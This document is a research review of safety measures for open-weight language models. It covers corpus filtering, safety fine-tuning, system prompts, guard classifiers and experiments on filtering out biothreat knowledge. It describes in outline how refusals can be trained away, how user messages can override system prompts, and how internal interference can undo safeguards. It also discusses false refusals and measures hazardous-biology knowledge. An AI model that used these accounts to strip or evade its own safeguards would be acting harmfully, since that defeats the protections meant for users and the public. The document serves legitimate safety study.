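# Safety work in the training of open-weight language models, and how far it protects without a separate guard classifier

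## Where safety measures act in an open-weight chat model

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Its developer publishes the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers set during training, but does not always publish the training data. Examples include Meta's Llama 2, OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1. Most people use such a model as a chat model, which holds conversations and follows instructions. Developers try to keep it from helping with fraud, abuse or weapons. They can choose the text it learns from, train it to decline certain requests, and supply a separate model that screens its inputs and outputs.

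The developer of a closed model runs the model and its safety measures on its own computers and can fix them later. A developer that releases the weights gives up that control. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could train away the model's refusals, and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

### Two requests

Two prompts from Meta's work on Llama 2 illustrate where each measure acts. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows how an early and a late version of the model answered "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars." The researchers also assembled 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, including a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. A well-behaved system refuses to write the email but provides the recipe.

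A chat model can make two kinds of error when it responds to a request. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the model should decline under the applicable safety policy. False refusal is declining a legitimate request because it looks unsafe. Whether the model should decline a request depends on the policy. For example, a company that trains its staff to spot fraud has an honest use for a sample scam email and could write its policy to allow one.

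A model's refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless ones mean little without each other, because a model that declines everything never complies with anything harmful. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both rates from the developer's own tests, in which Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. About one harmful request in nine was therefore neither declined nor redirected, and nearly one harmless request in five did not get a compliant answer.

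### The corpus

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, the corpus, from the tokens before it. Llama 2's corpus held 2 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering or declining requests. Given the scam request, a base model might write the email or continue with a list of similar writing exercises, depending on which continuation its corpus makes likely.

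Before pretraining, developers can filter the data by removing chosen documents or passages from the corpus. This would do very little about the scam email, because a begging letter with a false story takes only ordinary letter-writing, which no developer can filter out. Filtering makes more sense for hazards that depend on specialised knowledge. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's corpus for harmful content, above all hazardous biology, whereas Meta left such material in Llama 2's. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) interpret the experiments so far as showing that removing text on a whole scientific field can build a durable safeguard, but that filtering aimed at simpler dispositions, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not.

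Much of what a filter might remove from the training data is dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as laboratory virology. In principle, a crude filter could also remove harmless knowledge. If it dropped every page containing the word "crack", it would remove recipes for sweets that use the word, and the model would be willing to help with them but wouldn't know how.

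### The fine-tuned weights

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this training that teaches the model to decline or redirect harmful requests. Llama 2's safety fine-tuning had two steps, and most later chat models follow roughly the same steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write requests with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. Some of the answers are polite refusals. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 such examples for Llama 2. Training counts errors only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to respond to requests rather than imitate them. An early version of Llama 2 that had received only this fine-tuning still wrote the scam email in full.

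Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces written answers with comparisons. Annotators write a prompt, read two answers from the model and pick the better one. Meta collected over 1.4 million of these choices. From them the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the basic training loss is

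$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, so training pushes the two scores apart in the direction the annotators preferred. The chat model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model discourages it from finding odd text that scores well and reads badly.

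Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the method relied heavily on the tags.

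The scam request is the kind of prompt that gets tagged, and a finished scam email gets a poor safety score, so under this rule training shifts the model towards declining. The final Llama 2 did decline it, with a short lecture on fraud. Responses to the recipe request should be scored on helpfulness. But if the word "crack" lowered a good recipe's safety score below 0.15, the same rule would train the model to respond cautiously to recipe requests.

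An experiment at Meta gives that worry some support. Touvron and colleagues held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 samples and raised the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. Scores on risky prompts improved greatly and average helpfulness stayed level, but false refusals became more frequent. They remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 borderline prompts. A word like "bomb" could be enough to trigger one. A false-refusal rate therefore depends heavily on who picked the prompts, so Beam's 81.5% and Llama 2's 0.05% are not directly comparable.

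### Knowledge and willingness

Training can change both the information stored in a model's weights and the answers the model will give. A tester who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the dangerous answer is absent from the weights or present but withheld.

Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Safety fine-tuning mainly changes a model's willingness to help. Willingness is the only thing safety measures can change for the scam email, because any model that can write a letter can write this one. For a question about handling a dangerous virus, lack of knowledge may be the stronger limit, because a fully willing model that never learned the subject will give a vague or wrong answer.

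To measure what the larger gpt-oss model could do without its refusals, OpenAI gave it an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe prompts. The company calls the result a "helpful-only" version. It also trained a biology version on expert data and on web browsing, and a cybersecurity version on hacking exercises. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields.

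The same test shows that the distinction between willingness and knowledge is not strict. Fine-tuning normally changes willingness, but with suitable data it can also add knowledge, and the biology version was an attempt to do that. Knowledge can also come from outside the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model trained on a filtered corpus can still use dangerous information if a search tool or document supplies it.

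### The system prompt and the guard

The remaining measures act outside the weights. One is the system prompt, text that the operator (whoever runs the model for its users) places before every conversation. Meta found that a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" made Llama 2's answers to risky prompts safer. Meta then had the model answer such prompts with the line in place and trained it on those answers with the line removed, which moved part of the effect into the weights. It kept a new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. On harmless prompts, the technique made answers worse and caused more false refusals, so it was better not to use it on them.

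A system message works only to the extent that the model obeys it over the user. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize the system message over the application developer's message, and the developer's message over the user's. In one test where the user's message tried to override the system message, gpt-oss-120b followed the system message in 78.0% of cases, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI concluded that developers may get less protection from a system message in gpt-oss than OpenAI gets from one in o4-mini.

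A guard classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, so that software can block the unsafe ones. Meta's Llama Guard is one. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, describes several others, including Google's ShieldGemma, which checks for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. None of those four categories names fraud, so whether such a guard stops the scam email depends on how broadly it applies "dangerous content". An operator worried about fraud would want a guard with a category for it.

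A guard on the request can block the scam email before the chat model writes anything. A guard on the answer adds a second check, which can catch harmful text that came from an innocent-looking prompt. In the recipe example, the name of the sweet might trigger the first guard. A list of kitchen ingredients is unlikely to trigger the second, but the second guard cannot undo a block by the first. Guards of this kind can only turn an answer into a refusal, so they can reduce harmful compliance but cannot correct a false refusal by the chat model.

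### Three situations of use

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the safety measures built into its weights. A guard classifier runs only if the operator installs it, and the operator also chooses the system prompt. Any claim about the model's safety therefore needs to include who is running it and how. Most of the evidence covers three situations.

| Measure | Hosted service with a guard | Downloaded, unchanged, no guard | Downloaded and trained further by the user |
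|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Present | Present | Present, but new training or supplied documents can restore the knowledge |
| Safety fine-tuning | Present | Present | Weakened or gone, depending on the training |
| System prompt | The operator writes it and users cannot edit it | The user writes or deletes it | The user writes or deletes it |
| Guard on the request | Runs | Absent | Absent unless the user adds one |
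| Guard on the answer | Runs | Absent | Absent unless the user adds one |

The host in the left-hand column may be someone other than the developer, such as a hospital that downloads a model and puts a guard in front of it for its staff. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an external risk-control system around DeepSeek's official service and reports the model's safety results with and without it. The paper's figures for other companies' models include the effect of any external controls those companies apply, so they are not directly comparable with DeepSeek's results without its risk-control system.

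In the middle column, only the weights are left, so the model's own training is the only protection against the scam email. OpenAI acknowledges this gap, writing that some developers and enterprises will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

The right-hand column covers several kinds of user. Some set out to remove the refusals. Others train a model on harmless data for their own business and unintentionally damage its safety. Tse and colleagues list this risk under accidents rather than misuse. The person typing the scam request doesn't need to know how to train a model, because someone else can remove the refusals and publish the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of openly available text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

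Tse and colleagues are inconsistent about which mitigations still work after a model's weights are released. In their chapter on risk evaluation, they call safety training the only one that does. In their chapter on mitigation, they describe data filtering as one of the most durable defences available, arguing that downstream users can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. The second account fits better with how the two measures work, since both shape the weights that users download. They also call guards trivial to disable for anyone who holds the weights, but credit them with preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated users, which a guard can do only if it is left on.

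### What each kind of evidence can answer

The attack success rate is the share of individual adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful answer or action. The break rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the attack success rate would be about 2%, but the break rate with 100 attempts per scenario would be $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Tamper resistance is how much additional training or editing a safeguard can withstand once others have the weights.

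The evidence comes from six kinds of work, and each suits a different question.

- Developers' reports can answer what a company did to its data and its model. They seldom isolate the effect of any one step.
- Controlled pretraining experiments train otherwise matched models on different corpora, and so can answer whether a change in the data caused a change in knowledge or behaviour.
- Behaviour tests put harmful and harmless prompts to a released model and count the answers. Run without a guard, they answer how the middle column of the table performs.
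- Tests after further fine-tuning answer how much of that behaviour is left once a user has trained the model again, with or without bad intent.
- Classifier evaluations answer how many harmful requests and answers a guard catches, and how many harmless ones it blocks along the way.
- Release documents (model cards, licences, usage guides) answer which safeguards a developer supplies or recommends, and whom it expects to run them.

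## What developers report doing to the pretraining data

Few developers of open-weight chat models publish their pretraining data, so their own reports are usually the only account of what they removed from it. The Llama 2 paper of July 2023 is unusual because it explains a decision to remove very little. Developers of later models report more filtering, but most describe it in a sentence or two.

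### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's corpus

Meta built the Llama 2 corpus from publicly available text, used nothing from its own products, and left out certain websites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. Touvron and colleagues report no other filtering. They mention "more robust data cleaning" than for Llama 1 without describing it, so the corpus was probably not raw web text, but it had no filter for harmful content. *Dolma* (2024), the paper behind an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reviews what other developers disclosed and reports that Meta named neither the sources of its text nor the websites it excluded.

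One of Meta's reasons was that it wanted the base model to be useful for many tasks, including detecting hate speech. A company that fine-tunes Llama 2 to flag abusive forum posts, for example, needs a model that knows what slurs mean and how people use them.

Meta also worried about accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. Hateful text about a group shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary text by or about that group, so a filter can easily remove both. In Meta's word counts, terms for sexual orientation appear in 6.67% of documents, and "gay" appears in 14.8% of those, or about 1% of all documents. Meta's toxicity audit flagged only about 0.2% of documents. A filter that dropped every document containing "gay" would therefore remove at least four unflagged documents for every flagged one. Developers are unlikely to use a filter this crude, but longer word lists have the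 same weakness.

Finally, Meta argued that filtering pretraining data less aggressively makes safety fine-tuning easier. Touvron and colleagues write that models trained this way needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. The idea is plausible, since a model probably has to recognise abuse before it can learn to decline requests for it. But they give no numbers or comparison of their own, and cite only three earlier papers as evidence. Of Meta's reasons, this one matters most for the safety of a chat model, because if it is right, filtering the corpus makes safety fine-tuning harder. Later controlled experiments tested the claim.

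### What Meta's audit measured

Although Meta did not remove toxic text, it estimated how much of it there was. Touvron and colleagues took a random 10% sample of the corpus and scored the English documents with a version of HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. Its fine-tuning data came from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. The classifier gave each line of a document a toxicity likelihood between 0 and 1, and the document's score was the average over its lines:

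$$T(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i$$

where $n$ is the number of lines in document $d$ and $t_i$ is the score of line $i$. About 0.2% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher. That is a small share of a very large corpus. If those documents are of average length, 0.2% of 2 trillion tokens is about 4 billion tokens.

Because each document's score is an average over its lines, the 0.2% figure includes documents that are hateful through most of their length but misses longer ones with hateful passages. For example, a forum thread with five hateful lines that score 1 and 95 lines that score 0 would average 0.05, far below the threshold. The classifier also detects only hate. Calm, well-written instructions for making a weapon should score close to zero, so the audit doesn't measure how much dangerous technical material was in Llama 2's pretraining data.

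The audit also covered only English. By Meta's count, 89.7% of the corpus was English and 8.38% had no identified language, partly because some of it was program code. German came next, at 0.17%. Meta warned that the model might not be suitable for use in languages other than English.

Meta then tested the base models, before any safety fine-tuning, on prompts from ToxiGen and used an automatic metric to judge how many of their continuations were toxic. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, 24.60% were toxic. Llama 2 did no better than other open models of the time, and Touvron and colleagues speculate that the lack of aggressive filtering may be the reason.

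The gap of about three points between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the largest Llama 1 is weak evidence about their pretraining data, because scores varied more than that among models trained on the same data. The four sizes of Llama 2 shared one data mix, yet their scores ranged from 21.19% (34 billion parameters) to 26.10% (13 billion), a spread of about five points.

Meta concluded that developers should deploy Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning. Alongside the chat versions, it released the base models for research and commercial use, so people who downloaded the base models decided whether to do that tuning.

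### What later developers removed

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a paper on curating open pretraining data, divides toxicity filters into three types. A URL filter drops pages from websites on a blocklist. A lexicon filter drops pages that contain listed words. A classifier filter scores each document with a trained model, so what it catches depends on its training. Blocklists remove pornography well but are much worse at removing other toxic text, which is spread across the web. Some classifiers have a similar bias. Google's SafeSearch, which screened the data for the earlier model Gopher, mainly removes pornography. Aggressive filters of any type can also make a model less capable by removing good text.

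Within a year of Llama 2, Meta was filtering for more than personal information. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it removed websites that were likely to contain unsafe content, were known for adult content, or ranked as harmful under "a variety of Meta safety standards". It applied similar filters for personal information and unsafe content to other languages. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) calls this use of in-house standards "blackbox filtering" and finds that most proprietary companies filter with their own policies and tools.

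According to *Command A* (2025), Cohere first removed websites known for child sexual exploitation or other sexual content, then used a classifier to remove low-quality text, including more sexual content. Cohere's safety policy for the finished model covers five areas: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sexual content. The described filters target only the last two, so Cohere apparently left the other three mostly to fine-tuning. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists six kinds of content that the finished model should not produce and mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, but does not specify whether the filter followed the same list.

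OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss to remove dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material, reusing filters from GPT-4o, one of its closed models. The tools used for GPT-4o included OpenAI's Moderation API, which labels harmful text, and additional safety classifiers, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). They also screened out child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence. OpenAI specifies only the CBRN filters for gpt-oss, so it is unclear how many of the others it applied.

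*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper on gpt-oss, adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. This is weaker than removing them, because the model still trains on about half of the text, and a fact that appears in hundreds of papers can easily still be in that half.

The table shows what each developer's description of its safety filtering includes.

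| Model | What the developer removed | Method | Amount removed | Measured effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Websites rich in personal information | Excluded websites, without naming them | Not given | Not given |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Websites with much personal information, adult content or content harmful under Meta's standards | Website filters, with unpublished standards | Not given | Not given |
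| Command A (2025) | Child sexual exploitation and other sexual content | Known websites, then a classifier | Not given | Not given |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Not specified | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | CBRN filters from GPT-4o | Several biology datasets cut by about half, otherwise not given | Not given |
| Beam (2026) | Duplicates, personal data, sexual content and, according to a separate passage, operational cyber-offence material | Detailed for duplicates, otherwise "automated filtering" | Given for duplicates only | Not given |

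Developers most often report filtering out personal data and sexual content. Both can cause harm, and both are fairly easy to find with blocklists and existing classifiers, but they have little to do with fraud or weapons. Only OpenAI describes a filter for hazardous science.

The last column is empty for every model. Developers may have good reasons to withhold some details, since a list of the documents that a biology filter removed would help someone who wanted to misuse them. That reason doesn't apply to the percentage of tokens removed or to scores from before and after filtering.

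### Beam and knowledge of pathogens

Beam is a useful case because Reflection AI describes its data filters and also tests the model's knowledge of biology. The company removed duplicate and near-duplicate text so the model would memorise less of it. It also removed or redacted personal data and filtered out "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual material. It says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests Beam's pretraining filters had little such detection.

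In the cyber risk section of its report, Reflection AI says that it curates training data to exclude exploit collections, malware source code and "operational tradecraft". It doesn't mention this exclusion in its account of pretraining filters, so the exclusion may apply to pretraining, later training or both. The company also doesn't say how much data it excludes.

None of these filters is likely to remove knowledge of pathogens. Deduplication keeps one copy of each document, and it doesn't remove a laboratory technique that a hundred papers describe in different words. A detector for sexual content is unlikely to flag a virology methods section, and most such sections contain no private individual's data for a privacy filter to remove.

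Other choices probably increased Beam's scientific knowledge. Reflection AI found that a standard set of web-quality filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its technical web data, so it designed separate filters to keep them. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics text made up almost 24% of the pretraining tokens, and the model was trained on that text about twice on average. A later training stage added material from academic papers and advanced textbooks. The company does not say how much of this was biology, but its effort to keep technical text in general contrasts with OpenAI's halving of some of its biology data.

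Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models on four tests of biological knowledge. On the first three in the table below, a model got credit for a question only if it selected every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On the fourth, three other AI models graded its written answers. The human reference scores come from biologists. In at least two of the tests, they answered only questions matched to their expertise.

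| Test | Subject | Questions | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts | 100 | 61% | 1st | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, without explicitly hazardous material | 107 | 52% | 3rd, tied | 21.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General molecular and cell biology | 200 | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
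| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |

Beam's first place on the pathogen test means little by itself, because the top five models scored between 60% and 61%, and one point on a 100-question test is one question. Its score of nearly twice the human reference on the test closest to biological weapons is more striking. A model can have as much of this knowledge as any open model in the comparison even if its developers deduplicated the corpus and removed personal data and sexual content.

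Being able to answer such questions does not mean being able to build a weapon. Beam ranked eleventh of 13 on two tasks that required models to do multi-step DNA design with software tools. Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no science background. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and each had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero on the experts' scale.

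That result is somewhat reassuring, but the trial was tiny and involved no laboratory work. It also can't distinguish gaps in Beam's knowledge from refusals to answer. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the release adds no material risk beyond comparable open models. Beam could receive that rating even if it and those models all contained too much hazardous biological knowledge.

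### What an unfiltered twin would add

Measuring what a filter did takes a controlled pretraining experiment, with an unfiltered twin of the model for comparison. If $s_F$ is the filtered model's score on a knowledge test and $s_U$ is its unfiltered twin's score, the effect of the filter is

$$\Delta = s_F - s_U$$

The developers' reports include $s_F$ at most. A high $s_F$ shows that knowledge remains, so Beam's result is informative. But $s_F$ alone can't show how much knowledge a filter removed, or even, when it is low, that the filter worked.

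Other companies' models are poor substitutes for a twin because they also differ in size, data and fine-tuning. Reflection AI tested 13 models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the lowest score on the pathogen test was 48.3%. So gpt-oss-120b beat the human reference by at least 17 points, even though OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data for hazardous biology. The filter may have done very little, removed a narrow band of truly dangerous text that the test doesn't cover, or held down a score that would otherwise have been higher. Choosing between these explanations requires $s_U$.

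Comparing models' test scores can give a misleading picture of how developers filtered their data. Reflection AI does not report a targeted filter for either chemistry or pathogens. Yet Beam scored 62.4% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, near the bottom of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%, and its rankings alone might suggest that Reflection AI had filtered chemistry but not pathogens.

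The same problem affects Meta's argument that unfiltered data makes safety fine-tuning easier. Testing it would require a second Llama 2 trained on filtered data and fine-tuned the same way, but Touvron and colleagues report no such model.

Cost is an obvious reason not to train a full-size twin. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and a full-size twin would have taken about the same again. But a twin can be much smaller than the released model. Reflection AI already tests changes to its data by training series of small models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those used for any one token).

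In one such comparison, its own classifier for web-page quality beat a widely used open one, which would have needed about 1.35 times as much computing to reach the same result. These experiments measured how well the models predicted text. Reflection AI reports no equivalent experiment measuring how its safety filters affect dangerous knowledge, although it had most of the tools to run one. A small twin would give an estimate of $\Delta$, which the reports now lack, though small models may not predict exactly what happens in a model of Beam's size, and the company found little signal below 500 million active parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes twins of this kind, with an unfiltered baseline of 6.9 billion parameters alongside models trained on filtered data.

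## Controlled experiments on filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

Controlled experiments compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, a comparison that developers' reports lack. Both models have the same architecture, settings and amount of training text, so if their scores differ by more than scores normally vary between training runs, the filter is the likely cause.

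*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 and revised for the ICLR 2026 conference, applies this design to knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Most of its researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs, so any company that trains large chat models could easily afford similar experiments.

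### How the filter worked

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with many more academic papers and examples of following instructions. Filtering shrank the corpus, so training on the filtered data repeated some documents to reach the same total.

The filter had two stages. For the first, the researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from papers that experts had already selected as relevant to biological threats. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms, and software flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated whether each flagged document contained the targeted knowledge. Filtering the whole corpus added 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

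The researchers compared two main versions of the filter. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the final mixture. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

Most of the web text that the blocklist removed was probably harmless. Llama 3.3 70B reviewed about 75,000 flagged web documents, and the paper's counts imply that it classified only about 11% of them as containing the targeted knowledge. The blocklist includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", which are common in ordinary medical writing. The researchers deliberately removed too much so that they would miss as little as possible. They also released a model trained with a far narrower filter, which removed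 0.94% of the web documents, but did not run their main tests on it.

### What the filtered models knew

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The questions are easier to guess than their four options suggest. Random guessing scores about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models scored above 50% when they saw only the answer options.

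The researchers controlled for guessing in two ways. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without being given the question text, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions that never presented the options together. Instead, they calculated how likely the model was to produce each option on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most likely one as the model's choice.

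| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Biothreat proxy, options scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

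Because guessing alone earns 25%, the raw scores understate the effect. If $s_U$ and $s_F$ are the unfiltered and filtered models' scores and $c$ is the score from guessing, the share of above-chance performance that the filter removed is

$$L = 1 - \frac{s_F - c}{s_U - c}$$

On the multiple-choice test, $L$ is 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. The two filtered models' scores differ by only about 12 questions, which is too few to show that the weak filter works better. When the options are scored separately, $L$ is 105% for the strong filter and 84% for the weak one. The 105% means that the strongly filtered model scored slightly below the guessing rate. Two more combinations of the filter's stages gave similar scores, so the overall drop is unlikely to be due to a lucky training run.

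A filtered model might also score badly because the filter had removed examples of exam questions, leaving it unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, with biology removed by the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so missing knowledge is the better explanation for the lower score.

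The general scores changed little, apart from a seven-point rise on LAMBADA for the weak filter. Removing virology papers is unlikely to make a model better at finishing stories, so the rise is probably due to variation between runs. That variation is also a reason to give little weight to the strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU.

Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with and one without text that a classifier had labelled as harmful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. They describe the models only as medium-sized. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points), a drop of 2.9 points, or a third of the above-chance score. They found no significant loss on prose, code,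 mathematics, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology.

One of Anthropic's filters failed. In a preliminary test on synthetic documents, a large model prompted with a written definition of harmful content was the best of six classification methods. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after their smaller fine-tuned classifier, the resulting language model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents. A developer that reports only its classifier's accuracy could easily have used this filter and believed it worked.

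### Removing passages instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens instead. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show real weapons-related ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to produce a model that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew biology.

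The classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides to tell, for example, whether "virus" meant an infection or a computer program. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. A stricter version, which the paper calls removal, also replaced each medical token with a blank marker. Both versions kept the harmless sentences in documents that also contained medical ones.

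Token removal had by far the largest effect. Rathi and Radford measure the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. An unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing to match the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage to the model's ability in biology.

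The 7,000-fold figure measures how well a model predicts medical text, which is what the filter acts on. The question-answering results are a better guide to what a user would notice. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. They also gave worse written answers to common health questions, though the paper inconsistently reports the drop in correctness for token filtering as both tenfold and twentyfold. Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

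The experiment also bears on Meta's argument that unfiltered data makes safety fine-tuning easier. The results support this argument against document filtering but not against token filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. After this training, the model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

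The researchers' explanation is that a model can easily learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. This would work for a whole subject missing from the training data, but the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all of virology, but would struggle to teach it to refuse only the dangerous part. The approach might not work for abuse, since abusive messages use words the model has seen many times in other contexts.

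In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested broad and narrow filters on models trained on protein sequences instead of sentences. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and filtered out proteins from viruses. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the database entries, and the narrowest, aimed at viruses that infect humans, removed 0.11%.

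At 650 million parameters, the broad filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrow one but raised the model's error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. A carefully targeted filter may therefore achieve much of the effect of a broad one. That would benefit medical users of language models, but the result may not apply to English text. Databases label proteins by virus, whereas a web page about a virus can cover almost any subject.

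### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who holds the weights can train a filtered model on the missing material. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training filtered models on the 24,453 papers that had supplied the blocklist, going through the full set twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than any other safeguard in the comparison, and the paper reports an improvement of more than an order of magnitude. Earlier work had consistently undone safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

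As alternatives to filtering, the researchers tested two safeguards applied after pretraining. Circuit Breaking trains the model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal processing, which otherwise stays normal. The second safeguard combined Circuit Breaking with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity to bring out unwanted behaviour, then train the model against that behaviour. On ordinary questions, both did about as well as filtering, slightly better on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse when the options were scored separately.

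Even further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made Circuit Breaking ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores. Circuit Breaking seems to hide knowledge that is still in the weights. Filtered models have much less of that knowledge to uncover, and training on Wikipedia text is unlikely to add it.

In the tampering tests, filtering had one clear weakness: the filtered models did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions when the researchers interfered with their internal activity as they answered, instead of retraining them. The combination of Circuit Breaking and latent adversarial training resisted this better. The interference had little success when the answer options were scored separately, so the researchers suspect it improved test-taking tricks rather than restoring knowledge. Models with both filtering and Circuit Breaking withstood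 it better than models with filtering alone.

The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by having another model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then mixing the results into the final training phase. This made the filtered models slightly slower to relearn the subject, but it often raised their biothreat scores. The models may have learned enough vocabulary from the false papers to guess better.

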